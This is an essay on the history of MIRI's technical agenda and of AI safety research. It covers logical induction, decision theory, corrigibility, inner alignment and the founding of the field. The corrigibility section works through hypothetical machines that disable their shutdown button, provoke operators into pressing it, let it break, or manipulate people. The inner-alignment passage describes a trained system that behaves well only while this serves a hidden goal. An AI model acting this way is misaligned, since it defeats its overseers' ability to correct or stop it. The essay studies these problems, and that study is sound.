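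The AI can trust a successor that uses a weaker system of mathematics, but that successor would need its own successor to use a still weaker one, and so on. Each generation's mathematics would be weaker than the last's, even though each generation is supposed to be more capable.

Soares and Fallenstein knew that practical machines would reason mostly with probabilities, not proofs, but pointed out that similar obstacles had appeared in early attempts to combine probability with logic. They reported partial solutions for simple models. So far the obstacle has not delayed anyone, because developers test a new model after training it instead of using the old one to prove that it is safe. Löb's theorem would matter to a developer who wanted such a proof.

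### Probabilities for mathematics

Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about a coin toss but not about the answer to a sum that nobody has done, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. No real machine does, so an AI needs another way to decide how confident to be. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the problem with an imaginary box containing a complicated contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone might know every part of the contraption and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out would take too long.

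In 2016 the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant and his collaborators published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes it as a major breakthrough. They imagined a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs that look for patterns in the prices.

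Before anyone has calculated a certain distant decimal digit of pi, 10 cents is a sensible price for a share that pays $1 if the digit is 7, because each of the ten digits seems equally likely. If the market kept charging 20 cents for shares like this, a program could sell them on thousands of different digits, pay out on about one in ten, and make roughly 10 cents a share. Garrabrant and his collaborators required prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can set such prices.

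This was an advance on 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein could name several proposals but considered none fully satisfactory. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its long-run guarantees do not establish how good a particular price is today.

### What should a program do when it meets its copy?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

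If the players are identical programs, each will do whatever the other does, so they will get either 3 points each or 1 point each, and cooperating is better. The usual way of reasoning about causes misses this because neither program's choice physically affects the other's. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision theory that gets such cases right. It would have to define exactly what "would happen" if a program did something its code rules out. It would also have to define what counts as a copy, since the other program might be written in a different language or make the same choice only 98 percent of the time.

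Mihály Bárász and colleagues had made some progress on this earlier in 2014. They studied programs that can read each other's code before playing, including one that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which here makes trust possible instead of blocking it. The program cannot be exploited, because there is no valid proof that a defector will cooperate. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs with limited computing resources, as MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced.

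These puzzles are relevant to AI safety because an AI may well have to deal with people or machines that can predict its choices. It is less clear that engineers need the right theory in advance, because a trained system might learn to handle such cases without anyone writing down a general rule.

### The button that nobody could get right

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute on the problem of correcting AI systems. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. As Omohundro and Bostrom had argued, almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason not to cooperate.

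Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that has no reason to resist. They thought that penalising deception and resistance would only lead it to search for tricks the penalty did not cover. They compared such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil.

They studied the simplest form of correction, a button that tells the machine to shut down. Suppose the machine scores 10 if it continues working, and there is a 0.3 chance that the programmers will press the button. The machine can disable the button at a cost of 1. Suppose it can also provoke the programmers into pressing the button, again at a cost of 1, perhaps by doing something alarming. If shutdown is worth S, its options are worth:

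- leave the button alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × S
- disable the button: 10 – 1 = 9
- provoke the programmers: S – 1

| Value of shutdown (S) | Leave it alone | Disable it | Provoke the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | **9** | –1 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | **19** |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |

Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to a machine. If shutting down is worth nothing, the machine will disable its shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 20, it will try to get itself shut down, and it might do real damage to persuade the programmers to press the button. If shutting down is also worth 10, the machine is indifferent to whether they press the button, so it has no reason to interfere either way.

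S does not have to be exactly 10 in this example. The machine gains by disabling the button only if S is below about 6.7, and by provoking the programmers only if S is above about 11.4. But a more capable machine would probably lose less utility by doing either. If each action reduced its utility by 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between about 9.7 and 10.1. The designers would therefore have to set S more precisely for more capable machines, which they would also have more reason to fear.

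Making the machine indifferent creates another problem. Suppose the button is about to break and repairing it would lower the machine's utility by 0.1. If the machine makes the repair, its expected utility is 9.9 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it doesn't, it carries on working and gets 10, so it will let the button break.

A designer might try to fix this by giving shutdown a very low score when it goes badly. Soares and colleagues showed why this fails if the machine has to stay indifferent. They adapted a method of Armstrong's that adds compensation to the shutdown score:

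compensation = expected value of continuing – expected shutdown score.

For example, the machine might be writing software for cranes and bulldozers, where making them obey the button lowers its score by 0.1. The shutdown score is 0 if they stop when they should and –1,000 if they keep going. With the safe software, continuing is worth 9.9 and the compensation is 9.9, so shutdown is worth 0 + 9.9 = 9.9. With the unsafe software, continuing is worth 10 and the compensation rises to 1,010, so shutdown is worth –1,000 + 1,010 = 10. The machine chooses the unsafe software, however large the penalty, because the compensation always cancels it.

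The same formula can also make a machine arrange its own shutdown. Suppose the machine will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it does nothing, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then it continues only after heads, so continuing is worth 10, and the compensation makes shutdown worth 10 as well. The machine therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button after tails can't change how the coin landed.

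Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with the cranes, but it can lead a machine to accept bad gambles. Soares and colleagues had no solution that met all their requirements. They were not even sure what shutting down should mean for a machine halfway through constructing a building, since stopping the equipment immediately might endanger people nearby.

Burden et al. describe the paper as demonstrating that no value assigned to shutdown avoids bad consequences. Soares and colleagues showed only that the formulas they had tried would fail, though they thought it possible that no simple formula of this kind would work. They also suggested that a solution might require giving up the assumption that the machine maximises a score.

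In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) has since defended one of the bad cases, arguing for building machines whose goal is to be shut down. If such a machine gets hold of its own button, it will press it and stop, which is much better than trying to take over. Its escape would also warn people that it had become dangerously capable. Goldstein considers the risk that it would manipulate people into pressing the button and thinks it is not so serious. However, a developer who wants useful work from the machine has to keep the button out of its reach at least for a while, and during that time the machine has a reason to manipulate people.

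Even a corrigible machine needs a good goal, and Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody could write out human values in full, so a machine would have to learn them. Like Yudkowsky with his molecular smiling faces, they feared that it would learn the wrong lesson from examples of happy people. They wanted a machine that would notice and ask about anything its examples left unclear, such as whether the happy figures had to be real people. Of the problems on the agenda, this one is closest to what developers now face when they train language models, but the agenda had fewer results on it than on logic.

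### The secret research

An early LessWrong commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capabilities existed. The commenter thought the two had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Legg had raised a similar objection six years earlier. Soares and Fallenstein had accepted that their work might prove irrelevant, but thought it wiser to start early than to look for all the theory at the last minute.

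MIRI did move somewhat towards existing AI. In 2016 a group of its researchers published a second agenda, on machine learning. MIRI (2017) told its donors that it had begun to explore new directions that year while continuing with the first agenda. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the new work in general terms and invited software engineers to join. It also announced that the results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", because MIRI feared that publishing them might help others build dangerous AI sooner.

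According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares hoped to find a practical way to build advanced AI that would be easier to align and did not depend on gradient descent. Developers use gradient descent to train neural networks, adjusting a network's numerical settings in many small steps to reduce its errors.

In December 2020 he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work or moved to something else.

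Soares was writing about the secret research that began in 2017, not the 2014 agenda. MIRI had continued to publish work related to that agenda, including *Embedded Agency* in 2018, in which Garrabrant and Abram Demski explained the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing "infra-Bayesianism", a way for a machine to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities it can consider.

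A lack of money does not explain the failure. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, dozens of times the most its 2006 fundraising drive could have raised. Secrecy may have contributed, because outsiders could not find mistakes or suggest other approaches. It also made the work a weaker research program than the agenda had been, because newcomers could not work on problems they were not allowed to read, and could not learn much from the work after it failed.

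### From mathematics to a halt

MIRI did not find a new technical plan it believed in. Garrabrant introduced a new approach to cause and effect in 2021, but in 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. In 2023 he called publicly for a halt to advanced AI development. The same year, Soares became MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, who had run its operations, became chief executive.

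In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. If so, gaining time would help more than proving another theorem, and MIRI set up a team that year to study how governments could control AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that countries must agree not to build one. MIRI still held this position in 2026, when it was known mainly for policy work and public argument.

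Over MIRI's twenty-six years, its concern about superintelligence changed much less than its work on the problem did. The mathematical work ran from the first workshop in 2012 to at least 2021, and it was not the main project for the second half of that time, so "a sustained technical agenda" is a poor description of MIRI's history.

### Did the agenda found the field?

Citations suggest that the agenda had a modest direct influence. The research index SciSpace apparently lists 70 citations for the version that Soares and Fallenstein (2017) published as a book chapter, which is few for a founding document. But that count covers only one version of the agenda, and researchers who use an idea from it may cite a more specific paper or nothing at all.

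Corrigibility has lasted best. Burden et al. include it in their history of the field, and Goldstein compares a rival proposal with it nearly ten years later. In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind adapted the work on indifference to machines that learn from rewards, so that people could interrupt a machine without teaching it to avoid interruption. Armstrong later worked with Orseau, Legg and others on how a machine might manipulate the process by which it learns its goals.

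Another influential idea, "inner alignment", came out of MIRI after the agenda. In 2018 MIRI announced a forthcoming paper on it by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues. The problem is that even if training rewards exactly the right behaviour, it may produce a machine with some other goal, which behaves well only while doing so serves that goal. Burden et al. treat this as one of the two main ways alignment could fail. Hubinger later worked on the problem at Anthropic, where he could study it in real language models.

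Someone who thinks the agenda founded the field can cite these ideas and the people who worked on them. Paul Christiano, for example, co-wrote the paper on programs that read each other's code and a MIRI report on logical uncertainty, and later helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. The agenda also gave newcomers precise questions and a paper to read on each, which Joy and Rees had never done.

The case for other origins rests partly on the work alignment researchers do. They train models on human judgements, test them for dangerous behaviour, and examine the networks to see how they work, none of which requires Löb's theorem or logical induction. Burden et al. credit the deep learning revolution and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with attracting people and money after 2014, and they describe a shift from mostly theoretical work to experiments. Christiano's work on RLHF also supports this account,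 since RLHF does not depend on the mathematics he had worked on with MIRI.

Soares and Fallenstein drew on earlier academic work. One method they suggested for learning human values was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from the person's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had published on it in 2000, the year of Joy's essay. They also quoted the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who had called for safe autonomous agents in 1994, when Yudkowsky was fourteen. Weld and Etzioni expected society to reject autonomous agents unless they could be made safe, but Soares and Fallenstein worried that society would accept unsafe ones.

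The Institute's agenda is more likely to have shaped some of the problems the field studies than the methods it uses. An engineer could have invented RLHF without reading MIRI's work, but it is less certain that the same engineer would have asked whether a trained system might behave well only to avoid correction, before any machine was capable of this.

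## Which explanations of the difference hold up?

Joy, Rees and de Garis differed from the Singularity Institute in nearly every way that might matter. They posed no technical problem, had other careers, and recruited nobody to work on safety. Two of them also worried about several technologies at once. Comparing them with the Institute can't show which difference mattered, because any of them could explain the result. More useful comparisons are with groups that had some of what these three lacked: two AI researchers with a formal safety problem, a panel of the field's leading scientists, and the well-organised movement for molecular nanotechnology.

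### A first law for software

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, raised a safety problem from inside AI six years before Joy's essay. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), which they called a "call to arms", they asked how to stop a machine from doing harm while it carries out an order. In one of their examples, a software robot told to free up disk space does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

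They wrote two kinds of rule for planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A "dont-disturb" rule protects some condition C throughout the plan. Write W₀ for the world before the program acts and Wⱼ for the world after its jth action. The plan obeys the rule if

whenever C is true in W₀, C is also true in every Wⱼ.

For the software robot, C could be "this file is on the disk or on a backup tape", applied to each file. Before adding an action to its plan, the program checks whether the action would make C false. Deleting a paper that exists only on the disk would make C false, so the program has to copy the paper to tape first or find another way to free up space. If it can do neither, it refuses the order.

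A "restore" rule is weaker because it only requires condition C to be true again when the plan ends, and a direct order overrides it. For example, a program that unpacks compressed mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards, unless the order requires leaving them unpacked.

Dont-disturb rules apply only to conditions that were true at the start. If a rule protects the privacy of someone's files and one file is already public, the program doesn't have to hide it, but it must not expose any others. A program that does nothing therefore breaks none of the rules, so they can never contradict one another.

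This works in a very simple world. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the program knows everything relevant at the start, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. They left questions for other researchers, such as how to drop those assumptions and how to weigh a small harm against a large benefit, and didn't claim to have found the right design.

The paper easily passes the first two of the five tests, and the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the university funded it. But few people took up its call. Pynadath and Tambe did so explicitly seven years later in a workshop paper, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001). The rules would not have controlled a superintelligence, because somebody has to list the protected conditions in advance and nothing stops a cleverer machine from rewriting them. The Institute's early designs would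 not have controlled one either, but they attracted more people.

### The experts who were not alarmed

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants, including Etzioni, Milind Tambe and Andrew Ng. Nobody from the Institute and none of the best-known machine ethicists took part, though Wallach and Allen (2009) shared the list on their blog in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

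The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The chairs chose the place partly for that reason, but *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) limits the comparison. The biologists had just learned to modify genes and had recently paused their experiments, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the forthcoming film of the same name.

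Overall, the panellists doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that discussed these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. It still saw value in research on verifying what complex systems might do, and some members wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its risks. These suggestions were more specific than anything Joy had proposed, and they came from people who could have done the work or assigned it to their students.

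Very little followed. The panellists presented their discussions that July in a one-hour session at an international AI conference, IJCAI (2009). In August the chairs wrote that the final report was not out yet. Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted their text in a book three years later, still under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

Horvitz did come back to the subject. Early in 2014 he proposed a project to Stanford, which accepted it in June. As he described it in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a standing committee with changing members would appoint a new panel every five years to assess how AI was affecting people and society. He had concluded that a single meeting could not deal with such questions, and he chose a university because he thought it would be the most stable home.

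The study has lasted, but it isn't a program on keeping very capable AI safe. Loss of control was one of eighteen topics on Horvitz's list, along with privacy, warfare, neuroscience and the slow adoption of AI in hospitals. He expected missed opportunities to keep outweighing some people's worries about AI. He did ask what research would help with a dangerous superintelligence, and thought such research might reduce anxiety by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible.

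### A movement with donors and no science

From the mid-1980s, a movement supported Drexler's molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble objects atom by atom. The Foresight Institute promoted the technology and wrote safety guidelines for it, and its staff saw no conflict between the two. The institute's *Bill Joy today*, a short note on a 2003 interview with Joy, endorsed his remark that the good guys needed a head start.

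After leaving the Institute to join Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked into why this movement stayed small. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) compared it with cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Philanthropists kept both fields alive for decades, but neither attracted much scientific attention. When the American government created its National Nanotechnology Initiative, officials largely excluded Drexler and spent the money on more feasible chemistry and materials science.

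Muehlhauser suggested that both movements had made the same mistakes. Their advocates wrote for the public before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of the established scientists in neighboring fields, the chemists and cryobiologists. Those scientists resented the publicity and worked to keep the newcomers out. He stressed that he was very unsure of this, and that the slow growth might simply reflect doubts about whether the technologies could work.

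His account covers the people who promoted nanotechnology, and he did not study the safety work separately. But rules for self-replicating machines have little use unless someone is about to build one. If chemists and funders doubt that anyone can, a safety researcher has little to offer them.

The Institute also addressed the public first, and its founder was often scornful of academic AI. By Muehlhauser's reasoning, it should have stayed small, which it did until about 2014.

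### The cases side by side

These verdicts are judgements, and the one on nanotechnology is the least certain. "Building results" means that later work extended earlier work.

| | Problem others can work on | Method or open questions | Paid people | Building results | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings by Joy, Rees and de Garis | No | No | No | No | No |
| CSER | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
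| Machine ethics | Yes, for limited machines | Yes | Yes, mostly part-time | A little | Yes |
| Weld and Etzioni's first law | Yes | Yes | On research grants | Barely | No |
| AAAI panel | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Hundred-year study | Partly | Partly | Part-time | A little | Yes |
| Molecular nanotechnology and its safety rules | Yes | Partly | A few | A little | Yes, but small |
| Singularity Institute by 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | On a small scale | Yes |

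A table this short is better for ruling out explanations than for measuring how much each one mattered. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that a good technical problem is enough to start a program. But the table can't show whether money mattered twice as much as recruits, because there are nearly as many explanations as cases, and several explanations usually apply to the same case.

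The cases also overlap. Etzioni wrote the 1994 paper and sat on the panel, and Tallinn funded both CSER and the Institute. Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, later chose his case studies partly because they resembled AI safety in 2016. Scott Frickel, a sociologist who studies how fields form, told him in an interview that case studies give rich detail about one example but relatively little information about the wider conditions under which movements succeed (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*).

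### Prohibition, prophecy and problems

The most natural explanation, that the warners gave nobody a problem to solve, is true but partly circular. The first two tests require a problem and a place to start, so anyone who offers only a prohibition or a prophecy fails them by definition. The explanation is interesting only if having a problem also brings in staff, builds up results and keeps the work going.

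Joy's pandemic fund suggests that it can, although he had a bird flu scare and an existing drug industry to help him.

Weld and Etzioni's experience suggests the opposite. They supplied a precise problem, a partial solution and a list of open questions, and hardly anybody took them up. The Institute hired people from the start and published its list of problems fourteen years later. In the meantime, its staff were trying to build a Friendly AI, and a project like that can keep people busy even when its first plans are bad.

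A research program on safe AI eventually needs a problem to work on, and relinquishment could never have become one. But a good problem was not enough to attract researchers.

### Careers

Having another job does little to explain the difference, because nearly everyone in the table had one, including the people whose work lasted. Joy went into venture capital and Rees ran a Cambridge college, but the Andersons taught at universities and Horvitz worked at Microsoft. Horvitz got around the limits on his own time by giving the hundred-year study to Stanford and a committee. Rees eventually lent his name and influence to a centre that other people ran.

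Joy and Rees had other careers, which explains why they did not do the research themselves, but not why neither found someone else to do it. This explanation works even less well for de Garis, who spent two decades in AI and could have worked on safety without changing jobs.

Commitment probably mattered more at the Institute than it would have elsewhere. A university can replace a professor who loses interest, but if Yudkowsky had left the Institute for a better job in 2003, it is hard to see who would have continued his work.

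### Money and recruits

Money was more available than it seems. Joy's readers offered him some, Weld and Etzioni had federal grants, and the nanotechnologists had donors for decades. Unlike most of the others, the Institute had a way to turn interested strangers into colleagues.

Frickel and Gross would have predicted that this mattered. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), they argued that new fields grow much as social movements do, and that a movement is more likely to start when high-status people are unhappy with their field's dominant ideas. They proposed that it is more likely to succeed when it can get resources such as jobs and funding, when its members have places to spend time with potential recruits, and when they present their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people already in the field.

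Joy and Rees had status only outside AI. The AAAI panellists had status in the field and were mostly content with it. The Institute began with almost no status, and its talk of superintelligence put off many AI researchers. It did much better with recruits, who could take part in LessWrong, the Singularity Summits and the visiting fellowships. Weld and Etzioni had no similar community for students who liked their paper to join.

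Frickel told Muehlhauser that good ideas are necessary but not sufficient, because winning ideas have champions who organise support for them. The theory fits the Institute well, but one could easily fit it to many successful movements after the fact. Frickel and Gross offered their proposals as a starting point rather than a finished theory.

Later research on the field supports the emphasis on recruits. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) traced how a community that began in the early 2000s sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. The community supplies recruits with both arguments and people to discuss them with at each step. An undergraduate might read *Superintelligence* in a student club, debate it on a forum, get career advice, and end up at an AI company,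 still reading the forum.

This community also survived the sudden loss of a large donor. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed a great deal of money to it through a charitable fund, which dissolved after FTX went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues report that the community remains strong. Other donors were still giving, so its survival does not prove that it could manage without money.

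Bioethics is a useful comparison because its funding and recruits arrived at the same time. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million, spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s, helped transform medical ethics. Much of this paid for research centres, workshops and visiting scholars. Doctors had also left the subject to others, so theologians and philosophers became the experts. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. In Europe, where medical societies kept control of the subject, bioethicists had much less influence.

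AI researchers may have left a similar gap. If the 2009 panel had ended with a funded program on controlling advanced AI, graduate students who worried about the danger could have joined it. Without one, the Institute and Bostrom's group in Oxford were among the few places they could go.

### Several dangers at once

There is little evidence that worrying about many dangers, as Joy and Rees did, keeps someone from acting on any of them. De Garis wrote about one technology and still produced no program. CSER and the hundred-year study cover many subjects, and both have lasted.

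Breadth did affect what the work was about. It may have steered Joy towards relinquishment. AI control competed with seventeen other topics in Horvitz's plan, and with climate change and pandemics at CSER. A narrow focus seems to have helped the Institute keep working on AI, but it was not why the organisation survived.

### Was AI too weak?

Bart Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel with Horvitz, gave the best evidence that AI in the 2000s was too weak for experts to take the danger seriously. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, he recalled that its members had seen no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and felt alarmist. Many AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly, he said, because machines were finally starting to see and hear.

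Earlier researchers had built planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Selman's example was Stanley, a car that drove itself in 2005 but was effectively blind. Once a program could recognise what was in front of it, researchers could connect it to fifty years of other techniques. He said many researchers had given up on neural networks and had not predicted this advance.

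Selman took part in these events and had no obvious reason to play down the influence of outsiders, so his account deserves some weight. It also fits the later growth of research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that the number published each year had risen since 2016. They assumed that deep learning was part of the reason.

But weak AI can't explain why the Institute differed from Joy, because both faced the same weak AI. Nor did it make research impossible. Weld and Etzioni found a real safety problem in a program that deleted files, and Shulman and his colleagues could analyse the assumptions of machine ethics without a superintelligence to test them on. It did remove the ordinary reasons for a scientist to choose the subject. That left the few people who found an abstract argument convincing enough to act on, and the Institute was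 good at finding them.

Muehlhauser's history of neoliberalism describes a similar pattern. Free-market economists developed their ideas for decades while governments mostly ignored them, and had an alternative ready when the economic troubles of the 1970s discredited the usual policies. He thinks they succeeded probably mainly because big business supported them, and the Institute had no comparable backing. Even so, an unfashionable group can have a large influence if it survives until conditions change.

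Stronger AI did not remove every obstacle. Years after deep learning had begun to work, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed the risk of human extinction at length. The likely reasons they listed included the subject's origins in science fiction and computer scientists' habit of not writing about the harm their work might do. Researchers could also justify the same work by citing smaller, more familiar problems, such as accidents with self-driving cars.

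### The groups that nobody remembers

People may study the Institute only because it is still here. Suppose twenty small groups around 2000 wanted to save the world from advanced technology, and each had a 5 percent chance of lasting two decades. The chance that at least one would last is

1 – 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

A later historian would admire the survivor's determined founder and loyal donors, although several of the groups that disappeared might have had both. With only three such groups, the chance falls to about 14 percent, and the survivor's qualities would need more explaining. Nobody seems to know which figure is closer to the truth. The Extropy Institute, which had told Joy about unfriendly AI in 2000, closed in 2006, but one closure is little evidence of how many others there were.

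Survivorship explains less about the famous warners because, apart from Rees's late part in CSER, Joy and Rees never started safety programs that could have survived or failed. Luck also doesn't explain the list of mathematical problems or Tallinn's decision to finance a second centre. Nanotechnology's advocates survived too, but their subject did not become a large field.

Selection also affects who counts as a founder. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety has roots in decades of safety engineering, which people overlook when they treat the field as a response to existential risk. This picture comes partly from how they searched. They looked for papers with words such as "safe" and "robust", and the largest group they found dealt with noisy data and outliers, which has little to do with what Joy feared. They also left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the Institute's circle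 published. A history that begins with those forums is biased the other way, toward that circle.

Although the Institute survived, it does not always get credit for its early work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) names Bostrom as the first to describe alignment as a separate agenda for preventing harm, citing his work from 2011 and 2014, and then credits Russell and Dario Amodei with developing it. Yudkowsky had been writing about the problem since 2001. Finding out how much luck contributed to the Institute's survival would require listing the groups that worried about advanced AI around 2000, including those whose websites have disappeared, and comparing their money, members and plans with the Institute's.

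## Would Stuart Russell have founded the field anyway?

Five years before the Singularity Institute was founded, Stuart Russell asked in print what would happen if AI succeeded. He later built his approach to safety largely from his own research. But he became convinced that the danger was urgent only around 2013, and by then he knew some of the arguments of Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom. Donors with ties to the Institute or to Bostrom also paid for much of what he built. Without these thinkers and donors, he would probably still have started a research program, but it is less likely that he would have started a field.

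### A question from a novel

Soon after moving to Berkeley in the 1980s, Russell read *Small World*, a comic novel by David Lodge. In one scene, a young literary theorist asks a panel of famous critics what follows if everyone agrees with them, and the critics have no idea. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls thinking that someone could ask the leaders of AI a similar question, since they were trying to build machines as intelligent as people and had hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded.

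Russell and Peter Norvig raised the question in their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The final section of the first edition, published in 1995, is titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In it, they mentioned good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. Russell plainly did not get the question from the Institute.

He also tried to interest his colleagues by running a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s, but came away thinking that most people in AI did not want to discuss the long-term effects of major advances, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Although Russell had a post at a leading university and his textbook was becoming the standard one, he does not seem to have started any research on the danger for more than a decade after the workshop.

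### Working out what someone wants

Russell started the research he later used for safety. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward, such as the score in a video game, and the machine learns to get more of it. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), Russell posed the reverse problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine has to infer the reward from someone's behaviour.

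This is hard because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a robot sees its owner choose coffee over tea every morning. Coffee might be worth 2 to her and tea 1, or coffee might be worth 100 and tea nothing. Both might even be worth nothing, and she picks coffee out of habit. In their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell described all the rewards that would make a given pattern of behaviour the best one, and gave three algorithms for choosing among them.

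They suggested two uses. A machine could learn a skill from an expert, and a scientist could find out what an animal or other natural system is trying to achieve. Neither use involves controlling a superintelligence. Russell had the method long before he thought of applying it to AI safety.

### What changed by 2013?

The third edition of the textbook, from 2009, is the best evidence that the Institute reached Russell. It has three and a half pages on whether success in AI might end the human race, and MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reprints passages from them. Russell and Norvig mentioned a machine that kills everyone to minimise suffering, but they were more worried about one that changes as it learns, and they drew on Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter to discuss that risk.

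Russell and Norvig wrote that Yudkowsky wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start while accepting that their designs might be flawed. They explained that a fixed goal would not work, because a very powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that revises its own morals might notice that people feel free to kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and conclude that it may kill people for the same reason. Russell and Norvig also cited Omohundro's argument that even a chess program needs safeguards if it can alter itself.

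The passage has two authors, and it doesn't show which of them had read Yudkowsky. Norvig had spoken at the Institute's Singularity Summit in 2007, so he may have added the material. In the LessWrong discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, one reader asked whether Russell had personally dealt with MIRI, and people replying could cite only the textbook. Still, Russell put his name to those pages, so by 2009 he very probably knew the basic argument.

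Russell says little about what influenced him and names nobody who persuaded him. In his book, he says that by 2010 many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013 he had concluded that superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said that over the previous few years "the community has gradually refined its arguments" about why there might be a problem. He was most convinced by the argument about getting a machine's goals wrong, which he illustrated with Bostrom's paperclip example.

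Russell gave GiveWell a different reason. The case for waiting was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because AI was advancing much faster in many areas and companies could earn billions from small improvements. The two reasons are compatible. The outsiders had supplied an argument that Russell could have accepted in 2009, and progress in AI, which he would have seen without them, made it look urgent.

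A third influence had no connection with the Institute. In 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed Russell about autonomous weapons, and TIME reports that he became a vocal supporter of a ban. So even without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, someone would have asked Russell to think about the dangers of AI that year, though the request would have been about armed drones.

Russell was in touch with Bostrom's colleagues by the same summer. In August 2013 he chaired a panel at the IJCAI conference in Beijing, and one of the four speakers he introduced was Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. By February 2014 he was an adviser to CSER, which Tallinn had helped found. He told GiveWell that the paperclip argument applied both to writing a machine's goals by hand and to teaching them through rewards, and he listed Bostrom among the people worth talking to.

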